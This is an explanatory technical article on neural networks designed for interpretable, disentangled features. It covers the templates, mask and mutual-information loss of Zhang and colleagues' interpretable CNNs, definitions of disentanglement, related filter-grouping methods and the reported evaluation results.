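# Neural networks designed for disentangled, interpretable features: interpretable CNNs, capsule networks and InfoGAN

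## What does it mean for a learned feature to correspond to a concept?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights between the units, adjusting them until the outputs fit the training examples. What each unit in the middle layers responds to is a by-product of this process and is usually hard to interpret. A small family of networks adds a constraint, in the wiring or in the training objective, to make single features correspond to concepts that a person can name, such as the head of a bird or the slant of a handwritten digit. This family includes interpretable convolutional networks, capsule networks and InfoGAN, all from 2016 and 2017.

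### Neurons, filters and feature maps

A neuron multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight and adds up the results. In many image networks it then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a long-established design for images, apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image or of the layer below. Each position yields one number, and the grid of these numbers is the filter's feature map. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat the feature map as an n × n matrix x whose entries are never negative. A large entry in row i and column j means that the filter's pattern occurs at about the corresponding place in the image, and a map of zeros means that it occurs nowhere. Filters in the lower layers mostly respond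 to simple textures, while those in the higher layers are more likely to respond to parts of objects.

A feature is any quantity that a network computes from its input, whether the output of one neuron, one filter or a group of neurons. There is less agreement on what counts as a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, includes both familiar concepts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", and concepts that people have no natural way to describe. The three designs are meant to learn features that correspond to familiar concepts.

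For these designs, a feature corresponds to a concept when it responds to the concept wherever the concept occurs and to nothing else. The second condition is much harder to establish. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. For example, the images that most excite such a neuron contain curves at the expected angle. If one rotates those images, the neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next angle starts. A replacement neuron with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. Olah and colleagues still could not fully rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates the neurons.

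### Why ordinary training does not give single units a meaning

Ordinary training produced the curve detectors, so it can produce units that each correspond to a single concept, but it does not guarantee them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a filter in a high layer that fires for both the head and the legs of a cat. A peak in its feature map indicates that some part of a cat is present, but not which part. Olah and colleagues describe a single neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To look for a shared property, they generated images that excite the neuron, but found whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common.

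Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. Connections between polysemantic units are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which researchers can't examine separately.

Part of the reason is that the training objective scores only the final output. *Network Dissection* (2017) divides a network into a lower half f, which computes the outputs of a middle layer, and an upper half g, which turns them into an answer. It then rotates the middle layer's outputs with an orthogonal matrix Q, giving r = Qf(x), and replaces g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which undoes the rotation. The new network gives the same answer as the old one to every input, but each of its middle units is a mixture of the old units. Accuracy alone therefore cannot favour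 either set of units.

Training partly aligns a network's individual units with concepts, so the units are not arbitrary directions, and this limits the argument. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports an experiment that applied random rotations to a layer of AlexNet, an early image CNN, and counted how many distinct visual concepts single units still matched. A complete rotation significantly lowered the count, both for a network trained on scenes and for one trained on objects.

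A neuron may also respond to many things because the network represents more features than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network can do this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron outputs, with the directions nearly at right angles. The features interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as most of them are absent from most inputs. Each neuron takes part in many directions and so responds to many features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this research, that such polysemantic neurons also arise without superposition, when the features lie at right angles to one another but are not aligned with individual neurons, so finding one is not proof of superposition. Where superposition is the cause, reserving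 each filter for one concept reduces the number of features the layer can hold.

### Explaining a trained network or designing a readable one

One response is to leave the network as it is and explain it afterwards. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions that most strongly activate a unit in a trained vision network and uses them to separate the concepts the unit mixes, such as dogs, violins and oceans. The alternative is to constrain the network during training so that its units do not mix concepts. Zhang and Zhu (2018) make the same distinction in their survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*. They judged designing interpretable networks to be the more challenging of the two and found only a few studies that had tried it at the time, including interpretable CNNs, capsule networks and InfoGAN.

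Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for designing models to be interpretable in fields such as health care and criminal justice. In her view, explaining opaque models instead is "likely to perpetuate bad practices" and may do serious harm. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (2019), by contrast, argues that designed networks need special structures or training objectives, which limits where people can use them. It adds that most existing CNNs have neither and still need explaining, and that making a network more readable may reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concede that their own design may lose accuracy, though they hoped to keep the loss small.

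A term in the training objective may be meant to push a filter towards one object part, but whether the filter ends up representing that part still has to be tested, just as it would in an ordinary network. Advocates of designing networks for interpretability can pass over this question too quickly.

The three designs differ in what they want a feature to stand for.

| Design | What carries the concept | What the concept is | Example |
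|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable CNN | One filter in a high layer | One part of one category of object | The head of a cat |
| Capsule network | One capsule, a group of neurons with a joint output vector | An entity together with its pose (position, size and orientation) | A handwritten digit and its tilt |
| InfoGAN | One code among the inputs of an image generator | One factor of variation | The slant of a digit, whichever digit it is |

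InfoGAN generates an image from a code, while interpretable CNNs and capsule networks start from an image and compute features. Its concepts also differ in kind. Slant, for example, is a property that every digit has to some degree, and it isn't located in any one region of the image.

### What disentanglement demands

A factor of variation is a property that differs between data points and that could be set independently. For handwritten digits, *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) lists the digit's identity, its angle and the thickness of its stroke. For photographs of faces, it lists expression, eye colour, hairstyle and the presence of glasses, among others. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes how such data are generated in two steps. A value for every factor is first drawn from a probability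 distribution P(z), and an image is then drawn from a distribution P(x|z) that depends on those values. A disentangled representation separates the factors again, so that a change in one factor changes one feature, or one group of features, and leaves the rest alone. Locatello and colleagues add that disentanglement has no generally accepted formal definition, and they prove that no method can identify the factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

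The most usable definition splits the idea into separate demands. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call the list of feature values a code and ask three things of it:

- The code is modular if each feature conveys information about at most one factor.
- It is compact if only one feature, or a few, carry any given factor.
- It is explicit if some simple rule, for instance a linear one, gives the value of each factor from the code.

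Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, independently proposed nearly the same requirements, which they called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They score all three numerically, while Ridgeway and Mozer score only modularity and explicitness. Eastwood and Williams add that when there are as many features as factors, each feature should ideally equal one factor, though the features' order and scale may differ.

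A small example shows how the demands differ. Suppose that digits vary only in slant s (0 for left, 1 for right) and thickness t (0 for thin, 1 for thick), and that a network represents each digit with two features. A "simple rule" here means a single straight line dividing the plane of the two features.

| Code (feature 1, feature 2) | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (s, t) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
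| Sum and difference: (s + t, s − t) | No | No | Yes |
| Packed: (s + 2t, 0) | No | Yes | For thickness only |
| Random sign: (s, t or −t, by coin toss) | Yes | Yes | For slant only |

In the sum-and-difference code, both features depend on both factors, but half the sum of the two features gives the slant, so a linear rule still recovers both factors. The packed code places both factors in feature 1, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A cut between 1 and 2 separates thin from thick, but no single cut separates left (0 and 2) from right (1 and 3). With the random sign, a thick digit yields either 1 or −1 and a thin one yields 0, so no single cut separates thin from thick unless the sign is dropped first. Whether a code is explicit therefore depends on the classifier used to read it. As Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge, some codes that are not explicit for a linear classifier would be explicit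 for a more powerful one.

Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer would drop it, and they use orientation as an example. A single feature can hold an angle θ from 0° to 360°, but it places 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale although the two poses look almost the same. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps neighbouring angles together but uses two features. They also argue that forcing a network to find a minimal code can trap training in poor solutions. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) likewise treats modularity and explicitness as the defining properties, whereas *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports common agreement on modularity, explicitness and compactness. The orientation example is a strong objection if compactness means exactly one feature for each factor,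 but a much weaker one if it allows a few.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of transformations of the world, such as moving an object sideways or changing its colour, instead of factors. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes under one group of transformations and stays fixed under all the others. A subspace can have any number of dimensions, and some transformations have to share one. For example, rotations in three dimensions cannot be split into one feature per axis, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order.

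### Entropy and mutual information

Phrases such as "conveys information about" have an exact meaning, and interpretable CNNs and InfoGAN both build it into their training. The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values and p(x) is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information of X and Y is the amount by which knowledge of Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

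I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero if they are independent.

If all four combinations of slant and thickness are equally likely, the slant has an entropy of one bit. In the sum-and-difference code, feature 1 is s + t. Half of the time it equals 0 or 2, which determines the slant, and half of the time it equals 1, which leaves left and right equally likely. The average remaining uncertainty is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ bit, so feature 1 shares half a bit of information with the slant. By the same calculation, it shares half a bit with the thickness, so it is not modular. In the separate code, feature 1 shares one full bit with the slant and none with the thickness.

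InfoGAN's training objective rewards mutual information between the code and the generated image. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the generator a code with ten equally likely values. The code's entropy is log 10, or about 2.30 with natural logarithms, so the mutual information cannot exceed that. Zhang and colleagues reward mutual information between a filter's feature maps and a set of templates. Each template describes an ideal map with activity around one location, except for one template that represents images where the part should be absent.

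A code can carry a lot of information and still be hard to read. All four codes in the table share the full two bits with the pair of factors, but they differ in where the information is and how much work it takes to extract. An objective that rewards mutual information can favour readable features only through the choice of variables it applies to. In an interpretable CNN, this means the shape of the templates.

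## How does an interpretable convolutional network tie a filter to an object part?

The interpretable CNN of Zhang and colleagues uses a mask and an extra loss to keep a high-layer filter from responding at several places in one image or to several kinds of object. The mask deletes every response far from the filter's highest peak before the feature map reaches the next layer. The extra loss, added to the usual classification loss, changes the filter's weights so that it produces fewer unwanted responses. Both use the same set of templates, which describe what the feature map of a part detector should look like.

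### The templates

A cat's head may be at the top left of one photograph and in the middle of the next, so the peak of a head filter has to move with it. Each filter therefore has n² positive templates, one for every position in its n × n feature map. The template for position μ is also an n × n matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is

t_ij = τ · max(1 − β‖[i, j] − μ‖₁ / n, −1).

Here ‖[i, j] − μ‖₁ is the distance to μ in steps along rows and columns, so [2, 2] and [3, 4] are three steps apart. The weight is τ at μ, falls steadily with distance and stops falling at −τ. The constant β controls how fast it falls. Zhang and colleagues use β = 4 and τ = 0.5/n². They add a negative template, with −τ in every entry, for images without the part.

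On a 6 × 6 map, a position d steps from μ has the weight τ(1 − 2d/3), until this reaches −τ. The template for position [2, 2] looks like this, in units of τ:

| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
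| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only five of the 36 weights are positive. With β = 4, the positive zone extends a quarter of the map's width from the centre in each direction, so it covers roughly an eighth of the map at any resolution (25 of 196 positions on a 14 × 14 map). Responses outside this zone have negative weights, so they reduce the fit.

### The mask

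For each image, the filter computes its feature map x in the usual way, including the ReLU step. The network then finds the position μ̂ with the largest response and takes the template for that position as a mask. It multiplies the map by the mask entry by entry and replaces negative results with zero:

x_masked = max(x ∘ T_μ̂, 0).

Suppose a filter produces a 6 × 6 map with values of 6 at [2, 2] and 3 at [2, 3] for a cat's head, and 5 at [5, 5] for a leg. The highest value is at [2, 2], so the template in the table above becomes the mask.

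| Position | Response | Mask weight | Product | Masked response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2], head | 6 | τ | 6τ | 6τ |
| [2, 3], beside it | 3 | τ/3 | τ | τ |
| [5, 5], leg | 5 | −τ | −5τ | 0 |

With τ = 0.5/36, or about 0.014, the two surviving values are about 0.083 and 0.014. The overall shrinkage matters little because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. The mask removes the leg response, although it was almost as strong as the head's, and reduces the response beside the head from half the peak to a sixth of it. A small change in the leg response would not change the masked map, so the classification loss no longer trains the filter to keep responding to legs.

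The mask always comes from a positive template, even when the image shows an animal from another category. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the 2017 paper, explains that a new image's category is unknown at test time and that the strength of a filter's responses is not a reliable enough guide to it. A filter for cat heads therefore also passes on its strongest response when the image shows a dog, and the layers above have to process it.

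A masked map has a single cluster of activity regardless of what the filter has learned, so the cluster isn't evidence that the filter in the example has become a head detector. The filter still responds to both a head and a leg, and its weights have to change before it detects only heads.

### The loss

The loss uses the same templates to score the map before masking. The fit between a map x and a template T is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. In the example, the template centred on the head has a fit of 6τ + τ − 5τ = 2τ. The leg template has a fit of −4τ, and the negative template has a fit of −14τ. If the filter stopped responding to the leg, the fit of the head template would rise from 2τ to 7τ.

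Zhang and colleagues convert the fit into a probability,

p(x|T) = exp(fit(x, T)) / Z_T,

where Z_T is the sum of exp(fit) over the filter's maps for all training images. The loss for filter f is minus the mutual information between the set of maps **X** and the set of n² + 1 templates **T**:

Loss_f = −MI(**X**; **T**) = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)].

Here p(x) is the average of p(x|T) over the templates, weighted by their prior probabilities p(T). Each positive template has the prior α/n² and the negative one has 1 − α. The paper sets α = n²/(1 + n²), which makes all templates equally likely, at 1/37 each on a 6 × 6 map. Equal priors are convenient but hardly an estimate of how often a part appears. They imply that a part is absent from only one image in 37, but in a network that classifies thirty kinds of animal, a part found in only one kind will be absent from most images.

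A simplified example with two images and two templates shows what the loss rewards. The cat image produces a peak of 180 at the cat's head, with adjacent responses totaling 108, and the dog image produces no response. With τ = 1/72, the cat's map has a fit of 3 with the template centered on its peak and −4 with the negative template. The dog's map is all zeros, so its fit with both templates is 0.

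| | Cat's map | Dog's map |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the positive template | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability under the negative template | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The empty map gets a high probability under the negative template only because the cat's map fits that template so badly. If the two templates are equally likely, the mutual information between maps and templates is about 0.80 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. If the dog had produced the same map as the cat, the mutual information would be zero and the loss would be at its highest.

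Since mutual information is H(**T**) − H(**T**|**X**), the loss falls when the map leaves less doubt about which template applies. That doubt has two sources: whether the part is present at all and, if it is, where. Writing **T**⁺ for all the positive templates together and T⁻ for the negative one, Zhang and colleagues prove that

Loss_f = −H(**T**) + H({T⁻, **T**⁺}|**X**) + Σ_x p(**T**⁺, x) H(**T**⁺|X = x).

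H(**T**) depends only on the priors and never changes, which leaves two terms for training to reduce.

**The category term**, H({T⁻, **T**⁺}|**X**), measures the remaining uncertainty about whether the part is present. It is low if every map is either clearly active or clearly inactive. The paper treats active maps as belonging to the filter's own category and inactive maps as belonging to all the others, so it takes a low value to mean that the filter fires for only one category.

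**The position term** contains the entropy

H(**T**⁺|X = x) = −Σ_μ p̃(T_μ|x) log p̃(T_μ|x),

where p̃(T_μ|x) is the probability that the part is at μ, given that it is somewhere in the image. One strong, compact peak makes this entropy close to zero. Two equally strong responses at distant positions fit their two templates equally well and leave about one bit of doubt. The term therefore rewards a filter for firing at one place only.

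### Where the category comes from

As written, the category term contains no category labels. A filter that responds to only half of the cats and half of the dogs could score as well on it as a filter that responds to a single category. Zhang and colleagues use the labels when they compute the gradient, the direction in which training should change each response.

An interpretable convolutional network assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most, so nobody has to specify in advance which category each filter represents. The method adds up the responses in the filter's map for each image, averages these sums over the images in each category, and picks the category with the highest average. If the sums average 14 for cats and 9 for dogs, the filter is assigned to cats.

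The exact gradient would involve every template for every map. The paper keeps only one template T̂ for each map. If the image belongs to the filter's category, T̂ is the positive template at the peak, and otherwise it is the negative template. The gradient derived in the paper's appendix then reduces to

∂Loss_f/∂x_ij ≈ −p(T̂) · p(x|T̂) · log [p(x|T̂) / p(x)] · t̂_ij.

Only the template weight t̂_ij varies between positions. As long as the map fits T̂ better than it fits the templates on average, the logarithm is positive, and training raises responses where the template is positive and lowers them where it is negative. In the earlier map with a head and a leg, if the filter is assigned to cats and the image shows a cat, training strengthens the head response, strengthens the one beside it a third as much, and weakens the leg response. If the same map came from a picture of a dog, all three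 responses would fall by the same amount. Training is therefore likely to turn a small initial preference for cats into an exclusive one.

Zhang and colleagues justify dropping the other templates by saying that, after the early stages of training, exp(fit) is far larger for the chosen template than for the rest. This requires large responses. In the mask example, exp(fit) is 1.03 for the template at [2, 2] and exactly 1 for the next-best, at [2, 3], so the two are nearly equal. If all the responses were a hundred times as large, the ratio between the two values would be about 16 to 1.

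Each training step multiplies this gradient by a small weight λ and adds it to the gradient of the classification loss. The weight is 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the filter's average peak response. Both gradients therefore shape the filter, and the classification loss will favour parts that help to tell the categories apart.

### What the design assumes about parts

The shape of the templates and the rule for choosing between them imply several assumptions about what an object part is.

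The method assumes that a part appears once in each image. The 2019 paper states that the loss presupposes a single target object. If an image contained two cats, a perfect head detector would produce two peaks. The loss would penalise one of them, and the mask would delete it.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) assume that each object part belongs to one category, so that dogs' eyes and cats' eyes, for example, look different when seen with their surroundings. If this assumption fails, training suppresses a good eye detector on every category except its own, and the network needs a separate eye filter for each animal.

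A part has to be compact, because the filter's responses must fit inside the positive zone, a small diamond around the peak. A long tail or a snake's body would fit badly. The part doesn't need a name. According to the 2019 paper, many filters should settle on regions such as the head and neck together, or the place where the torso meets the tail.

If a filter responds at many places in one image, Zhang and Zhu consider it more likely to describe a texture, such as colours or edges, than an object part. For paired parts such as eyes, they argue that the left and right can have different filters because their surroundings are mirror images and so not identical. This seems reasonable for eyes, which have the nose on only one side, but less so for a horse's four legs.

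The 2019 paper's claim that one peak per map "ensures each filter to represent a specific object part" is also stronger than the loss can support, because the loss depends only on the arrangement of responses in a map, not on the image content under the peaks. Suppose a filter responds to both a cat's face and a cat's hindquarters. In a photograph that shows both, it produces two peaks, and the loss penalises it. If every photograph shows the cat either from the front or from behind, each map has one clean peak in the right category, and the loss does not penalise the filter. The pressure towards a single part therefore comes from images in which the competing parts appear together, which may be enough for most animal pictures.

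### Labels, cropping and the choice of networks

The loss uses only the category labels that any image classifier needs. Zhang and colleagues used labels for heads, legs and other parts only to evaluate the trained filters. Their experiments also relied on hand-drawn bounding boxes, however. To train a network that separates one kind of animal from all other images, they cropped the positive examples to the animal's bounding box. Cropping helps to make the single-object assumption true and keeps the animal's size in the frame fairly constant, which suits fixed-size templates. The method should be harder to apply to uncropped photographs with several objects.

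Zhang and colleagues started with four image classifiers, AlexNet and three VGG networks, pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They made every filter in the top convolutional layer interpretable and inserted another interpretable layer above it, with 256 filters for AlexNet and 512 for the VGG networks. They then trained the layers above from scratch and fine-tuned the rest. They did not apply the filter loss to the lower layers, because the templates do not suit the textures that filters there detect.

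They also left out residual networks "to simplify the story". In these widely used CNNs, skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, so a single feature map can contain the patterns of several filters, and a constraint on the map no longer constrains just one filter. The loss can still run on residual networks. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained the 2017 design on ResNet-18, a residual network, to compare it with their own design. But the loss does not separate the contributions that a skip connection has added together, so the problem of mixed maps remains.

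### The 2019 version

The journal version keeps the templates and the algebra but describes the loss as minus the mutual information between the feature map and the part's location, with a dummy location for images that lack the part. The templates serve only to estimate how probable a map is for each location. Part labels could directly supply the probability of each location, but without them the network has to use the peak of its own feature map as the location.

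In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also began adjusting β during training instead of fixing it at 4, and made the weight of the filter loss shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of passes through the data. The constraint is therefore strongest early on, while the filters are still forming. They state that the mask is separate from the loss, and add networks with the mask but not the loss to distinguish the effects of the two.

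One of its listed drawbacks comes from giving each filter a single category. A layer with 512 filters has about 85 per category for six categories and 17 for thirty. With a thousand categories, as in the usual ImageNet task, it would have about one filter for every two categories. The layer would have to grow with the number of categories, or classification would suffer.

### Groups of filters instead of templates

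The 2017 paper ended with plans for filters that describe textures and filters that several categories share. Shen and colleagues, including Quanshi Zhang, the first author of the earlier papers, extended the approach to regions such as the sky behind a bird. They object that the original filters can represent parts only in "ball-like areas", as expected from the shape of the templates.

Their compositional CNN has no templates. It divides the filters of a layer into K groups, and the filters in a group should all respond to the same part or region. The similarity of filters i and j is

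s_ij = ρ_ij + 1,

where ρ_ij is the correlation between their feature maps across the training images. It ranges from 0 for filters with exactly opposite behaviour to 2 for filters that rise and fall together. The loss compares the similarity inside each group A_k with the group's similarity to all filters Ω:

Loss = −Σ_k (Σ_{i,j∈A_k} s_ij) / (Σ_{i∈A_k, j∈Ω} s_ij).

With four filters in two groups and no correlation between any two of them, each group has a ratio of 6/10, and the loss is −1.2. If the two filters in each group become identical, the ratio rises to 8/12 and the loss falls to −1.33. The loss reaches its minimum of −2 only if the two groups also become perfectly negatively correlated with each other.

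Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights while the groups stay fixed and regrouping the filters while the weights stay fixed. Shen and colleagues show that the regrouping step is equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing items into clusters by their pairwise similarity. They regroup after each pass through the training data and use 5 groups in most of their single-category networks, and 16 for a large collection of celebrity face photographs. For networks with several categories, they add a loss that is lower when images of the same category activate the same groups.

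Correlation places no limit on the shape or size of a region, so a filter can cover a wing, a whole body or the background. But it ties a filter less closely to any one concept, because the loss compares filters only with one another. If all the filters in a group responded to both heads and legs, their responses would match perfectly, and nothing like the position term would penalise the two peaks. Shen and colleagues argue that the filters in a group verify one another's patterns, but this agreement only makes a pattern stable and doesn't restrict it to a single part.

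### Filters for classes instead of parts

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) required only that each filter respond to one or a few object classes, not to a particular part. Their network learns a matrix G of gate values between 0 and 1, with a row for each class and a column for each filter. A filter might have a gate value of 1 for cars, 0.4 for trucks and 0 for everything else.

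During training, an image can take two paths. On the standard path, the network works as usual. On the gated path, it multiplies each filter's output by the gate value for the image's true class, so that a filter for cars contributes nothing to the classification of a cat. The full loss is

L = CE(y‖ỹ) + λ₁ CE(y‖ỹ^G) + λ₂ d(‖G‖₁, g).

The first two terms are the classification errors (cross-entropies) on the standard and the gated path. The last term penalises the matrix if its entries add up to more than a limit g, which forces most of them towards zero. Every filter must keep a gate value of 1 for at least one class, so none is switched off entirely. If the network still classifies well using only the filters that the gate lets through for a class, those filters must carry the information about that class.

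The gated path blocks most filters, so it produces much weaker gradients than the standard path. To keep the standard path from dominating, Liang and colleagues alternate between the two in different passes through the data. At test time they use only the standard path, because the gates require the true label. The mask in the 2017 design depends only on the peak, so it stays in place at test time.

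Training sets the gates, so similar classes can share a filter, and a class can have as many filters as it needs. Liang and colleagues examined 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Of the 64 filters in the last convolutional layer, each class typically had about six to itself, and the classes shared the remaining four or so. This method relaxes the assumption that categories have nothing in common, but its filters have a coarser meaning. A filter that responds only to cats may respond to the head, the legs and the fur, and the loss does not penalize this.

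*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also groups filters by class. It divides the filters of a late layer into one cluster per class, drawing the assignment at random from probabilities that the network learns along with its other weights.

### Filter losses in recent work

Two recent surveys still include the template loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists it under interpretable CNN filters, alongside the compositional version and class-specific filters. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) groups it with other losses that give feature maps an interpretable spatial pattern. A filter-grouping loss reappears in a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts named by people and then classifies from them.

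*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) presents a CNN whose feature maps line up with classes instead of parts. Averaging the maps of its second-to-last layer shows which regions of the image count towards each class, and the paper proves that these maps are identical to those of Grad-CAM, a common method for explaining trained networks. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) has a goal close to that of the 2017 paper, finding distinctive points on objects, but it selects among filters after they have formed. Many of its filters learn only noise, and those that respond more strongly tend to be more selective, so it keeps the strongest-responding filters for each image.

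## Do interpretable filters stand for parts when they are tested?

Zhang and colleagues tested their filters against the part labels in three collections of animal photographs: the ILSVRC Animal-Part set (30 kinds of animal, with boxes around heads and legs), Pascal VOC Part (six kinds, with the outline of each part) and CUB200-2011 (11,800 photographs of birds, with the centres of 15 landmarks). In almost every comparison, the interpretable filters matched labelled parts better than ordinary filters did. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the filter loss, and whether a high score means a filter responds to only one part.

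### The two measures

**Part interpretability** adapts a measure from *Network Dissection*. For each filter, Zhang and colleagues collect the responses at all positions in all test images and keep the strongest 0.5%. On a 14 × 14 map this comes to about one position per image on average. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, these positions form the filter's region in that image. The next step compares the region with the outline of each labelled part by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together. If the region covers 30 squares, the head covers 50 and they share 20, the IoU is 20/60, or 0.33. Any value above 0.2 counts as a match. The filter's score is

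P_f = max_k (share of the images with part k in which IoU > 0.2),

so only the best-matching part counts. *Network Dissection* required an IoU of just 0.04, which Zhang and colleagues considered too lenient for parts.

**Location instability** uses only the peak of the feature map. If a filter detects shoulders, its peak should be at about the same distance from the head in every photograph. The measure divides the distance between the peak and a landmark by the image's diagonal, then takes the standard deviation of this ratio over the 100 images to which the filter responds most strongly. It averages these standard deviations over landmarks and filters. A value of 0.1 means the distance typically varies by a tenth of the diagonal.

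In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues discuss the limits of both measures. Part interpretability depends on the estimated size of the filter's region, which existing methods can only approximate, and it favours filters that match a named part. Location instability avoids both problems but relies on an animal's parts staying at fairly constant distances from one another, so it would not work for the head and tail of a snake. Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation of filters an open problem.

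### Scores and accuracy in 2017

The main comparison trained separate networks to tell one kind of animal from all other images, with ordinary networks fine-tuned on the same data as the baseline. These are the averages for Pascal VOC Part, with the ordinary network first and the interpretable one second:

| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
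| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 |

VGG-16 gained most on dogs, where part interpretability rose from 0.534 to 0.900. VGG-S gained least, and on sheep its score fell from 0.287 to 0.251. On the 30 ILSVRC animals, location instability fell from 0.144 to 0.085 for VGG-16 and by similar amounts for the other three networks.

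The error rate of VGG-16 more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%, although its accuracy fell by only 3.27 percentage points. Accuracy rose in networks that distinguished all six VOC animals at once. With a softmax loss, which makes the categories compete for each image, it rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with a clear meaning early in training make the rest of the learning easier.

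The interpretable networks had a convolutional layer that the ordinary networks of 2017 lacked. A simpler possible explanation is that the additional capacity helped with the harder task.

### How much the extra layer and the mask contribute

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues controlled for the extra layer when measuring location instability, but not when measuring accuracy. They added an ordinary layer to each ordinary network and measured its filters again. On the bird photographs, the added layer reduced the instability of VGG-16 from 0.137 to 0.097, and the interpretable version reached 0.076, so about two thirds of the apparent gain came with the extra layer. On the ILSVRC animals, the added layer reduced instability from 0.144 to 0.121, and the interpretable version reached 0.085, so the layer accounted for about two fifths of the gain.

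A second control kept the mask, which deletes responses far from the peak, but removed the filter loss. In the top layer of VGG-16, trained on single VOC categories, instability was 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with the mask and the loss. The loss made almost no difference to top-layer instability in the other three networks either.

In the interpretable layer just below the top one, adding the filter loss to the mask did reduce instability further. For VGG-16 on VOC, instability was 0.139 with ordinary filters, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss. On the ILSVRC animals, the values were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. The layers probably differ because of their inputs. Masking a map leaves its peak where it was, so it cannot directly improve that map's location score. But the top layer receives maps that the layer below has already masked, each with a single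 cluster of activity, and this may be enough to steady the top layer's own peaks.

The mask has a more direct effect on part interpretability, because Zhang and colleagues compute that score from masked maps. A filter that responds to both the head and the legs of a cat can score as a head detector because the mask removes its response to the legs. An ordinary filter with the same responses is scored without a mask. Separating what the filter has learned from the effect of the mask would require scoring the interpretable filters before masking or masking the ordinary ones too.

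The journal version includes one test on unmasked maps. It measures a layer's purity, which is the share of its filters' total response that falls inside the mask's positive zone, around the peak. With the loss, purity on VOC rose from 0.370 to 0.566 for VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 for VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 for VGG-S. A filter that responded equally everywhere would score about 0.13, since the zone covers roughly an eighth of the map. The loss clearly concentrates the responses, and this is the best evidence that it changes the filters themselves. However, 43% of the response in VGG-16 lay outside the zone, where the mask would remove it.

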